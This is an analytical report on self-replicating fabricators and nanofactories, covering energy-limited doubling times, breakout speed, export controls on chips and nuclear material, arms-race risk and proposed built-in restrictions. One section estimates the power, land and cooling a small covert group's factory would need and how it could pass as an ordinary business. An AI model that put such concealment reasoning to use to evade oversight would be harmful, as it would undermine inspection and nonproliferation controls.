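The owner of one fabricator can buy electricity or fuel. A group that wants to keep growing without suppliers must also make its own power stations, and those take energy to build. The energy payback time is how long a power system takes to produce the energy that went into making it. If nothing else were a constraint, the fastest possible growth would be

growth rate = 1 ÷ payback time

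and the system would double in 0.69 times its payback time.

Solar farms now take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. Much of their mass keeps the panels working outdoors for decades, which is unnecessary in a system that doubles every few weeks. In a 2026 follow-up to his work on economic growth, Binder designed a solar farm to last one year. Its panels resemble the plastic sheeting that farmers spread over soil, and steel staples pin them to the ground. They contain two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and weigh about 100 grams per square metre. Batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron, then release it at night by letting the iron react with air.

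With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, the design takes 0.90 megajoules to build for each watt of average output. About 0.15 of that goes into the panels, 0.17 into storage and 0.57 into cables, converters and power lines. Since one watt is one joule per second, the payback time is

900,000 joules ÷ 1 watt = 900,000 seconds

or a little over ten days. If industry could make every material with the least energy that thermodynamics allows, it would be about 3.4 days.

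The ten-day figure leaves out the factories that make the panels, batteries and power lines. This hardly matters when growth is slow, because a smelter spreads the energy used to build it over decades of output. If everything doubles every few weeks, most smelters are only a few weeks old and have produced little. Including factories and building delays raises the shortest doubling time for this design to 16 days. Binder also tried designs without storage or without long power lines, and added transport delays of up to 12 days at each step in the supply chain. The shortest doubling times ranged from about ten days to a month.

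These are limits on energy production and do not predict how fast an economy would grow. Binder thinks that robots, vehicles and chips might take longer to reproduce than the power system because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse. The design also depends on technology that is not ready. One of the battery's catalysts has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. The factory sizes and construction times are design estimates that Binder produced using Anthropic's AI model Claude. Even with the factories that exist now, he calculates a doubling time of about a month before delays, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on new plant designs.

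Some elements would run short as the system grew. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (trillion watts).

| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts (million tonnes) | Needed for 1,000 terawatts (million tonnes) | Known reserves (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | At most 0.19 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 |

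Caesium and iodine, both used in the light-absorbing layers, would run out first, before output reached 100 terawatts. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though it would cost more to get, and Binder expects that designers could leave out the caesium. He told Forethought that a shortage of raw materials is not a hard barrier to growth. These numbers mostly support him, because the shortages come after several doublings and there are ways round them.

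Land would run out soon afterwards. At a sunny site, Binder's panels deliver about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Meeting the world's present demand would take about 450,000 square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Sweden. Covering all the land on Earth would give about 6,000 terawatts. Growing from the first area to the second would take between eight and nine doublings, or less than five months at 16 days each.

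A nanofactory would face most of the same limits on power. A battery stores energy in chemical bonds, and making the battery also requires making and breaking bonds, so building storage always takes a good deal of energy unless the working material is nearly free, like iron ore. Nanotechnology doesn't make bonds stronger or remove the need for metal or some other conductor to carry power across a country, so Binder thinks a nanotechnological economy that stored and transmitted power would still take weeks to double. His argument is weaker for transmission than for storage. Power lines and converters account for more than half of the energy in the design, so Drexler and Pamlin's quantum wires would make a large difference if they worked.

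The exception is a system in which each machine uses sunlight where it falls and stops at night, which would need no power lines or batteries. The thickness of the panel would limit how fast such a system could double, and Binder cannot rule out a doubling time of several days. Algae double in a couple of hours, but they don't have to generate electricity or hold up large structures.

Phoenix's factory, which copies itself in a day, would be even faster. It could keep up that pace only by using energy that somebody had already collected. Hydrocarbon feedstock is convenient because it is also a fuel, but it makes the owner depend on whoever sells propane or natural gas.

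### Heat and land for a tonne a day

A small group has no need to cover continents. Suppose that it wants to make a tonne of product a day, enough for a sizeable arsenal or a growing stock of machines. For an inefficient assembler, Freitas and Merkle assumed about 56 megajoules of wasted energy per kilogram of carbon. If none of this comes from the feedstock, the factory needs an average power of

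1,000 kg × 56 MJ/kg ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 650 kilowatts

which is about as much electricity as 500 American homes use. On solar power alone, at 40 watts per square metre, it would need

650,000 W ÷ 40 W/m² ≈ 16,000 square metres

or 1.6 hectares, a little more than two football pitches. Running at night would take about a third more, because batteries lose some of what they store. If Drexler's more efficient factory performs as calculated, it would need only about 46 kilowatts and 1,100 square metres, which would fit on a warehouse roof.

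Nearly all of the 650 kilowatts ends up as heat. The group could remove it with ordinary cooling equipment, either by evaporating about 23 tonnes of water a day or by blowing about 54 cubic metres of air a second through the building, which would warm the air by ten degrees.

The group might also want to avoid buying feedstock, since regular deliveries leave records. Air contains about 0.2 grams of carbon per cubic metre, so collecting a tonne a day would require all the carbon dioxide from nearly five million cubic metres of air. That is 55 cubic metres a second, about the same flow as for cooling. But turning carbon dioxide back into carbon takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, so the solar field would grow to at least 2.6 hectares.

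A small group couldn't hide all this in a house, because the panels would be visible from the air and the building would look warm to an infrared camera. But many farms have a solar field of that size, and many small factories and cold stores use hundreds of kilowatts. An inspector would see an ordinary business and would need some other reason to look inside. At a kilogram an hour, the inefficient factory needs about 16 kilowatts and 390 square metres of panels, which would attract even less attention.

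A larger operation would be much harder to hide. Making a thousand tonnes a day would take 650 megawatts, the output of a large power station or 16 square kilometres of solar panels. Extracting scarce elements from ordinary rock would also reveal a small factory. If a factory made a tonne of product a day and 1% of it were copper, the group would have to dig up about 170 tonnes of rock a day. At 3 megajoules of heat per kilogram, sorting the rock would take 5.8 megawatts, nine times as much as the factory itself. The group would need a quarry to do this, but it could get the same copper from a few coils of scrap cable.

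How far an input stays scarce therefore depends partly on how much of it the owner wants.

| Input | How far it would stay scarce |
|---|---|
| Chips, precision machines and special materials | Hardly at all, once the machine's range covers them and the owner has a working design |
| Carbon, silicon, aluminium and iron | Hardly at all |
| Copper | Scarce for a much larger world economy; easy for a small group to get as scrap or replace with aluminium |
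| Rare earths | Less scarce than now, because sorting would improve and some products could do without them; dysprosium would remain difficult |
| Gold, platinum and similar metals | Scarce in bulk; easy to get in traces |
| Uranium-235 and plutonium | As scarce as now for anyone without the means to separate isotopes or run a reactor; no substitute |
| Energy | Easy to get for a small factory; a limit on how fast a self-sufficient system can grow |
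| Land and cooling | Easy to get and disguise at a tonne a day; very hard to hide at a thousand |

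## What would become of restraint that rests on scarce inputs?

An embargo is easiest to keep when few firms could break it. Suppose each supplier of an input independently has a 99% chance of honouring an embargo. If there is only one supplier, as there is for the most advanced lithography machines, the embargo holds 99% of the time. With ten suppliers it holds 90% of the time, with a hundred 37%, and with a thousand almost never. Anyone who owned a general-purpose fabricator could supply whatever it makes, including more fabricators, so every new owner would be another possible supplier.

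Smuggling would also do more damage than it does under present controls on AI chips, which can tolerate quite a lot of it. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, needs high-bandwidth memory to make them. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of that of its American rival Nvidia. But a single smuggled fabricator that can copy itself could become a million fabricators.

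### How long a breakout would take

The number of times an owner has to double its machines is

doublings = log₂(required capacity ÷ starting capacity)

and the breakout time is that number multiplied by the doubling time. Going from a 1-kilogram machine to 1,000 tonnes of machines is a millionfold increase, which takes about 20 doublings.

Published doubling times range from about a year to a few hours. Binder's automated economy doubles about once a year. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings, and Phoenix's factory copies itself in a day. Open Philanthropy lists production systems from *Nanosystems* that double in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.

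| Doubling time | From 1 kg to 1,000 tonnes | From 1 tonne to 1,000 tonnes | Recovering from the loss of 99% of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 years | 10 years | 6.6 years |
| 1 week | 20 weeks | 10 weeks | 6.6 weeks |
| 1 day | 20 days | 10 days | 6.6 days |
| 10,000 seconds | 2.3 days | 28 hours | 18 hours |

These times assume that the owner uses all output to build more machines and never runs short of feedstock or power. Ordinary factories could not start from a kilogram, so for them the yearly figures are only an illustration. A country that already had a tenth of the automated factories it wanted would need a little over three years to build the rest.

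Raids would have to be very thorough. An enforcer who destroyed 99% of the machines would set the owner back by fewer than seven doublings. To stop the growth, the enforcer would have to destroy half the machines in every doubling time, for as long as the owner kept trying.

Most of the growth also comes at the end, when there is little time to react. An inefficient molecular factory making a tonne a day would draw about 650 kilowatts, as many small businesses do. If such a factory doubled daily and inspectors paid attention only to sites drawing more than 10 megawatts, they would have about six days' warning before it reached 1,000 tonnes. The owner could avoid even this warning by keeping a tonne of machines at each of a thousand sites.

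Governments seldom move that fast. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, aims to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium or plutonium within about a month. In 30 days, a stock of machines that doubled weekly would grow nearly 20-fold. After detection, somebody still has to decide what to do. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but didn't write a rule against renting the same chips abroad until November 2026.

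An automated economy that doubled once a year would double only four times in four years, so slow governments could still catch up with it. If it doubled every week, they would need to have agreed on their response beforehand, and if it doubled every day, a meeting to discuss the problem might come too late.

### Advanced AI chips

The rental rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it should stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing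 to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units on the scale that US export rules use for chip performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each.

Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, though qualifying American-owned companies are exempt.

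The controls have had a large effect. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia about 6 million. Each of Huawei's latest chips has only about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's best, so Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 25 times smaller. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, largely because it cannot buy the lithography machines that print the densest chips and China probably won't have its own until later.

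A fabricator that could make leading-edge chips would remove this obstacle. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres runs on about 113,000 chips. If each chip contains five grams of silicon, together they contain less than 600 kilograms. A factory producing a kilogram an hour could make them in about 24 days if its owner had a working design. The servers, cables and cooling equipment would weigh far more, but they are much easier to buy.

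US jurisdiction would shrink too. The November rule covers American chips anywhere, even inside foreign products. It would not cover a chip that another country designed and made for itself, unless the design or the fabricator used American technology.

Large data centres would remain visible, at least for a while, because a fabricator would not eliminate the heat they produce. Cottier and Bye studied the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on four buildings and worked out how much heat these could remove, which gave a capacity of 286 megawatts. Blurred fans and a plume of water vapour showed that some of the buildings were running.

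Estimating a site's computing power from its heat is harder. Even after using Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside the Horinger site, Cottier and Bye could say only that it probably has the computing power of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Their central estimate is about 7% of the computing power of the largest American site. Without sales figures or known chip types, the range would be much wider. If new chips did a hundred times as much work per watt, the computing now at Horinger would need only about 3 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary industrial building.

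A chokepoint also lasts only as long as its holder wants to use it. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. So a policy change in Washington could undo several years of scarcity without any new technology. The US government can tighten its chip policy again, as it did in November, but it could not take back a fabricator that had already copied itself.

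### Nuclear material

Nuclear controls would hold up better because they cover material as well as equipment. Inspectors keep account of uranium and plutonium, and a fabricator could not make either by rearranging common atoms, so that accounting would remain just as useful. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, under agreements with 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

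Export controls on enrichment equipment would weaken much more. They work by making specialised machinery slow and difficult to buy, and a capable fabricator could make much of it from carbon. A state preparing a programme would then leave fewer traces in trade records, and inspectors would have to rely more on watching mines, uranium stocks and known nuclear sites.

Iran shows how badly inspection can fail even without fabricators. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that 17 months after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran still had not let inspectors back in. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, as the attacks began, was 440.9 kilograms. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency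 can no longer establish how much there is or where it is.

Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has visited. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Uranium is as scarce as ever, but its scarcity is of limited help in controlling enrichment when nobody can check on the material.

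Fabricators would also make attacks on enrichment plants less effective. The 12-day campaign in 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, and it bought time partly because such plants are slow to replace. If a state could make new equipment in a few weeks, bombing the old equipment would delay its programme only that long. Removing the uranium would still set a programme back a long way. Governments would therefore have more reason to secure nuclear material and less reason to rely on sabotage or air strikes against equipment.

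A small group would be in a worse position than a state, because it would probably start with no enriched material and no mines. For such a group, the guards at existing stockpiles would matter more than any export licence.

### Destructive power in many hands

Nuclear material is an unusual case, and many new weapons might need nothing scarce. Phoenix and Treder worried mainly about these weapons. Phoenix told GiveWell in 2014 that attackers would probably have a large advantage, because defenders would face so many weapons of so many kinds and sizes.

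Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom adds that people's motives vary so widely that a few will always want to do great harm. Fabricators would be one way for technology to reach that point.

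The number of owners makes a big difference over long periods. Suppose that one success would be irreversible, and that each owner independently has the same small chance each year of trying and succeeding. With a thousand owners, that chance would have to be below about one in a million for restraint to have a 90% chance of lasting a century. With a million owners, it would have to be below about one in a billion. For the same 90% chance over a long reflection of ten centuries, each figure would have to be ten times lower.

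Phoenix himself replied that biotechnology has many dangerous uses that nobody has pursued, and that petrol might have sounded terrifying before it was sold on every main road, yet it never became a major threat as a weapon. Petrol's record suggests that most owners won't misuse a dangerous material, but a person with a can of petrol can do only limited damage. Biotechnology is a better comparison, although its dangerous uses have so far required considerable skill.

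80,000 Hours points out that the technology might help defenders too. Better medicine would make pandemics less deadly, and states might prefer precise defensive weapons to nuclear ones. This could make some attacks survivable, but it would do little about a project with irreversible effects. Defenders would also have to prepare for every type of attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

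### One owner far ahead

Fabricators might not spread at all. Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* that the first state to build assemblers could create a decisive military force with unprecedented speed. He therefore cared a great deal about who would lead, and hoped democracies would use their lead to build defences. Phoenix also thought a large enough lead could bring decisive military advantage.

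If two countries grow at the same rate and one starts earlier, then

leader's output ÷ follower's output = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

In Binder's example, production doubles every year, so a two-year lead means four times the production. At that pace, a three-month lead would mean only 19% more. If production doubled every week, the same three months would mean 13 doublings, or about 8,000 times the production.

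Davidson and MacAskill ask whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. They suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. An economy growing at 2.3% a year does take roughly 30 years to double, but doubling output doesn't by itself produce 30 years of technological progress. A country with twice as many factories can make twice as many of the same missiles without making better ones. To gain a technological lead, it would have to put the extra output into research and new weapons, which also take time.

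Under a dominant owner, restraint would no longer need chokepoints. The owner could inspect everyone else, threaten them or destroy their machines before they had many. It might protect a long reflection very effectively. But nobody could withhold anything from the owner, so whether it carried out irreversible projects would depend on its own institutions. Forethought lists both new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies among the coming challenges. Binder explains why such autocracies are a danger here. A state whose machines do the work and the fighting no longer depends on its citizens for taxes or soldiers, and rulers who live on oil money already show that this kind of independence can lead to autocracy.

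There is good reason to doubt that dominance would come easily. A rival with nuclear weapons could still threaten the leader's cities, however many factories the leader had. The leader's growth would also slow as land and power ran short, giving followers a chance to catch up. If the factories doubled in number only once a year, followers would have years to copy the technology before then. The case for dominance is therefore much stronger for a nanofactory that copies itself in days than for ordinary automated factories.

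Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could have a structural advantage in building up industry, which could let them achieve industrial dominance even after losing the race to advanced AI. Denying China chips may therefore have less effect on who leads in fabricators than on who leads in AI.

### Racing and striking first

A state that expects a rival to pull ahead has a reason to act early. Phoenix worried that such a state might attack before the rival got the technology, wreck the rival's technical base, or insist on extremely intrusive surveillance. During the Cold War, each superpower could count the other's missiles and be fairly sure that enough of its own would survive an attack. Phoenix thought that fabricators would produce weapons so varied and quickly changing that nobody could make this calculation with confidence.

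The physicist Mark Gubrud, who wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security*, also argued that rapid self-replication would make an arms race unstable, because a small early advantage could become overwhelming. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who has worked with him, responds to this problem by proposing preventive arms control, in which states agree to limit a type of military technology before anyone deploys it.

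To check such limits, inspectors would have to count production capacity rather than finished weapons. A nanofactory making solar panels one day could make drones the next, so a count of finished weapons would reveal little about how many the owner could have in a week. Counting capacity is quite practical if it doubles yearly, because factories are large and a false declaration would take years to matter. If capacity doubled daily, the count would be out of date before the inspectors finished their report.

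Nuclear weapons may also restrain a race. A state that can already destroy its rival has less need to strike early if it trusts its own weapons to survive an attack. Fabricators would be most dangerous if one side began to doubt that its weapons would survive. Bostrom's vulnerable worlds include such a case, in which powerful states can destroy each other and attacking first is safest.

Phoenix came to think, reversing his earlier view, that the technology would be safer with a loose community of hobbyists and academics than in a secret government programme. Development would be slower and more public, and no country would be likely to get far enough ahead to frighten the others. But this approach reduces the risk of a race by increasing the number of owners, which disperses destructive power more widely. Restricting the technology to a smaller group of closely watched owners would limit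 that dispersal but increase the risk of a race.

### Would abundance remove the reasons to fight?

Binder thinks that within about a decade of full automation, everyone on Earth could live like a wealthy American. Automated factories could make houses and hospitals as easily as drones, so the main limits would be political. If people fight because they are short of things, they should then have less reason to fight.

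Some motives for invasion would surely weaken, since a country that can make its own fuel from sunlight and air would not need to invade anyone for oil. But Binder estimates that the higher living standards would take more than ten times the world's present physical output. In the early years, investors would bid for machinery and construction workers, pushing up the prices of physical goods.

Abundance would also leave many old causes of war in place. Two governments could still fight over the same city, since only one can rule it and no factory can make more of it. Fear of a stronger neighbour might grow, because any increase in its output would also increase the number of weapons it could make. Self-sufficient countries would no longer need trade, which Treder saw as a reason to stay on good terms. Many of the projects that worry advocates of a long reflection come from conviction or ambition,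 and their backers would carry them out more readily if everything were cheap.

### Buying time

Binder thinks competition would make it very hard to hold growth back. In the words of his interview with Moorhouse, it makes "low-growth restraint unstable". If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to the next. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI systems, and there would always be a reward for breaking the agreement.

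The pressure applies to how a country spends its output as well as to whether it automates. According to Binder, an economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months, against about every 12 if it reinvested everything. If two countries started with equal industrial output, the one that reinvested everything would have four times as much as the other after five years. A government that let its citizens enjoy their new wealth would be taking a military risk.

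Binder's argument is strongest once many countries can build the machines. Before that, most countries would have to import their first robots and chips, and the governments of the few suppliers could block the exports. These chokepoints could therefore delay the arrival of fabricators, even though fabricators would eventually eliminate them.

Restricting AI is the best way to delay both nanofactories and fully automated ordinary factories. Nanofactories are probably decades away unless AI speeds up research, and ordinary factories can't be fully automated without AI that can run them. A halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose would postpone both by keeping anyone from assembling enough chips to build such AI. Chip controls cannot stop work like CBN's, though, which needs a few very good microscopes and some patient chemists. If titotal's guess of at least 60 years is right, a halt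 to advanced AI might provide a delay of most of a century, which is still less than the shortest period suggested for a long reflection.

The present controls, by contrast, slow China while American companies continue as fast as they can, so they may increase the American lead without delaying the first fabricator. That lead could be useful if the United States used it to proceed more cautiously, but it could also alarm China in just the way that Phoenix feared.

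Controls also weaken over time, because a refusal to sell gives the buyer a reason to develop a substitute. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in the supply of usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Some chokepoints can therefore tighten while others loosen, but it would be unwise to rely on any particular one lasting for generations.

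Governments might also get less notice than they hope. Phoenix thought a secret national programme could develop atomically precise manufacturing in as little as ten years. It would not have to hire the most famous physicists and chemists, so outsiders might never notice that anyone had stopped publishing. But 80,000 Hours considers warning signs very likely. One example it gives is the founding of commercial research companies, and CBN Nano Technologies is already such a company.

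Any delay from chokepoints is most useful before the first fabricator exists, while governments can negotiate inspections and decide who may build the machines. Hesitating for a year at that stage sets them back about a year, but once somebody has a machine that copies itself every week, a year is long enough for the number of machines to double 52 times.

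## Could access to the machines themselves be restricted?

If fabricators could make the chips and centrifuges that governments now withhold, governments might try to withhold the fabricators instead. Drexler told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that policies like those for nuclear weapons could probably control access to nanofactories, but that no existing policy would effectively stop someone from developing one independently. Supporters of molecular manufacturing have worked on how to restrict access since the 1990s, mostly by looking for restrictions they could build into the machine.

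### Machines that hold no instructions

Von Neumann's self-copying machine, NASA's lunar factory and every living cell carry a complete set of plans for themselves. Drexler pointed out in *Nanosystems* that molecular machines don't have to, and Merkle developed the idea into the broadcast architecture. One central computer stores the plans and sends each instruction, such as "move your arm one nanometre to the left", to many simple constructors, which carry it out without storing it.

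The constructors can then be smaller and simpler, and the operator can switch them all to a new product by sending different instructions. Freitas and Merkle also call the design "inherently safe", because no constructor can work on its own. They compare it to a cell, whose nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes.

Controlling the constructors from a central computer protects the public from runaway machines but not from the machines' owner. Whoever runs the computer can use the constructors to build weapons or more constructors. A thief who stole a few constructors could connect them to another computer, unless they accepted only instructions with the right encryption.

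A related design makes the machine depend on a "vitamin", meaning a fuel or ingredient that doesn't exist in nature. This creates a deliberate chokepoint, which would last only until some machine could make the vitamin. A fabricator with a wide enough range could make any stable molecule composed of common elements. A rare element would be a better choice, provided that each machine needed more than a trace of it.

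### Factories without free-living replicators

Both designs address the fear of escaped replicators, or grey goo. Phoenix and Drexler's *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) gave a more basic answer. As Jacobstein summarises it in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), a hierarchy of machine tools can do the manufacturing without any general-purpose device that copies itself. A tool taken out of its factory would be as harmless as an unplugged light bulb.

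Phoenix told GiveWell that grey goo would need a mobile miniature factory, an equally small processor for raw materials, a computer in every machine and a way of gathering food. The machines would also have to be too small to clean up easily. Nobody would combine all this by accident, but Phoenix thinks somebody will probably try to make grey goo eventually.

The argument is convincing about accidents, but it gives little reason to think chokepoints would last, because a nanofactory fixed to a workbench can still make another whenever its owner wants one. "Exponential" in the paper's title refers to this kind of growth, in which factories make more factories.

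### The Foresight guidelines

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in California to draft rules for developers. Drexler and Merkle took part. The participants modeled the rules on US guidelines for genetic engineering, which privately funded laboratories had followed voluntarily.

The Foresight Institute's 2000 guidelines say that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment. They also discourage designs that could evolve. Any machine that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it so that a single copying error scrambles all of it, which prevents slightly altered machines from surviving. Replicating systems should also keep records of what they make, and designers could give them expiry dates.

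Under the guidelines, anyone could have the products of molecular manufacturing unless they threatened global security, but developers would share the capability to develop the technology only with responsible actors who had accepted the guidelines. Insurers could offer discounts to those who complied, and those who refused might lose access to patents and markets.

Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, became the first corporate supporter of the guidelines in June 2000. According to Freitas and Merkle, its president wanted even military funders to demand a pledge to follow them. Zyvex employed both Freitas and Merkle, so its endorsement was hardly independent. The guidelines also influenced the House of Representatives' version of the 2003 nanotechnology bill, which called for a study of safeguards, including who should have access to molecular manufacturing. Congress left the question of access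 out of the final law.

Voluntary rules might prevent careless mistakes by people who want to follow them. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. Chokepoints are valuable because they can stop even such an adversary.

### The restricted nanofactory

Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, proposed a stricter system for the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Their personal nanofactory is about the size of a microwave oven and builds only what a central authority has approved. It would work like this:

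1. A designer submits a product to the authority.
2. The authority checks the design, adds any conditions and puts a cryptographic signature on the file.
3. A user asks a nanofactory for the product, and the nanofactory contacts the central library.
4. The nanofactory verifies the signature and the conditions. Some medical tools might need a doctor's request, for instance, and some products might be legal only in certain countries.
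5. It builds the product and reports back.

The nanofactory could require a permanent connection and disable itself if anyone cut the connection. It would report attempts to open it, and the authority could remotely shut down every unit of a model after discovering a flaw.

Phoenix and Treder also wanted to leave room for invention. Designers would work with ready-made blocks a thousand atoms wide, or about 180 nanometres at the density of diamond. A block could contain a motor or a computer, but no equipment for mechanosynthesis, so nobody could assemble a nanofactory from approved blocks.

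Somebody could still assemble a weapon. Phoenix and Treder would have software check each design for stored energy, mechanical soundness and computing power, and have people review the harder cases. These checks should catch a bomb or a drone more easily than a part that is dangerous only in combination with others, such as a centrifuge rotor, which is a stiff tube with no computer inside.

They wanted people to have these machines at home, partly for security reasons. Heavy restrictions would create a black market, and a second, independent project to build a nanofactory would be more dangerous and much easier than the first. If most people could already make what they needed, fewer would have a reason to start such a project.

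Drexler proposed limiting the machinery as well as the software. He told Open Philanthropy that the most effective safeguard would be to build nanofactories that could physically make only a narrow range of products, and that their makers could carefully widen this range over time. Converting one to make dangerous weapons would be very difficult without tools as capable as a general-purpose nanofactory.

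I think Drexler's version is the safer of the two, because a machine with no production line for nanofactory parts cannot copy itself, whatever software it runs. A software lock leaves the full capability in the machine. Under Drexler's version, the number of machines would depend on whoever held the general-purpose ones, much as the number of leading-edge chip plants now depends on ASML. It would be less convenient for owners, who would have to go back to the supplier whenever they wanted a new kind of product.

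Both versions leave somebody with unrestricted machines. An army would be very unlikely to accept a factory that was blocked from making weapons, and few governments would let a rival decide what they could build. Phoenix and Treder say far more about what the central authority would do than about who would run it. Drexler says that ensuring people build only safe nanofactories is mainly an institutional problem.

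### When one machine fails

The main weakness, which Phoenix and Treder identify themselves, is that anyone who found a way to build unapproved products could make an unrestricted nanofactory and hand out copies. The other proposals have the same weakness, because one broadcast system in the wrong hands or one developer who ignored the guidelines would be enough to defeat them.

If a billion households owned restricted nanofactories, and each machine had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in this way each year, there would be about one failure a year. That would be an extraordinary safety record for any other product, but here a single failure could produce any number of unrestricted machines.

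Phoenix and Treder think engineers could make the controls "virtually unbreakable". Remote shutdown would help if the authority found a flaw before anyone else did. But it wouldn't affect an unrestricted copy, because nobody would build one with a connection to the authority.

Some writers therefore want defences that work after a failure. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed an "active shield", a kind of immune system that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (Howard, 2002) quotes Bill Joy's objection that the shield could attack the living world, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. Jacobstein replies that natural immune systems are useful despite such failures. Even a perfect shield would be designed to find replicators loose in the environment, so police would still have to find an illegal nanofactory that might be in somebody's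 garage.

### DNA synthesisers and 3D printers

Governments already have some experience with machines that make whatever their owners specify, such as benchtop DNA synthesisers, which make short pieces of DNA from a sequence the user types in. Most laboratories still order DNA from companies, many of which check their customers and compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms. With a benchtop machine, no company handles the order, so the machine or its manufacturer has to do the checking, much as in Phoenix and Treder's system.

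In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy DNA and synthesisers only from suppliers that screened orders. It did not bind private buyers. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. That December, the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory.

Voluntary screening did poorly in at least one test. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders for material from the 1918 influenza virus that good screening should have stopped. Of 38 suppliers, 36 filled them. The result shows how far practice can fall short of a sensible rule, but because the test covered mail-order companies, it doesn't show how well controls inside a machine would work.

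Firearms law mostly regulates guns rather than the printers that can make them. Since 1988, US law has banned guns that metal detectors cannot find, including all-plastic printed guns. A 2022 rule extended serial numbers and background checks to many kits for making guns at home, and the Supreme Court upheld it in March 2025. In 2023, US police recovered 27,490 suspected home-made guns and sent them for tracing, up from 1,629 in 2017. These figures include guns made from kits and partly reflect better reporting, so they don't measure printing alone.

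Some governments have tried to control the design files. In 2013 the US State Department ordered an American group to take down plans for a plastic pistol, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. In 2015 New South Wales, in Australia, made it a crime to possess such files without authorisation, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Courts can punish people caught with the files, but copies that have already spread remain in circulation.

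In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring manufacturers to equip 3D printers with technology that blocks the production of guns. This is similar to a restriction that could be built into a nanofactory. Many colour copiers already block the copying of banknotes by detecting a pattern that central banks print on them. But gun parts carry no such pattern, and some look like ordinary brackets or tubes.

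These machines differ from a nanofactory in what happens after a restriction fails.

| Machine | What the owner must keep buying | Result if one machine escapes its restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Benchtop DNA synthesiser | Specialised chemicals or enzymes | One unrestricted machine, until its supplies run out |
| Desktop 3D printer | Plastic and spare parts; ammunition for a printed gun | One unrestricted printer, although design files can spread |
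| General-purpose nanofactory with a software lock | Common feedstock and power | As many unrestricted nanofactories as the feedstock and power allow |

Controls on 3D printers and DNA synthesisers are worth having even if they miss a few per cent of cases, because neither machine copies itself. A printed gun also still needs ammunition, and turning a piece of DNA into a dangerous organism takes considerable skill. A nanofactory could copy itself, so controls on it would have to be much closer to perfect, and experience with the other two machines gives no reason to think governments know how to achieve that.

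### Treaties

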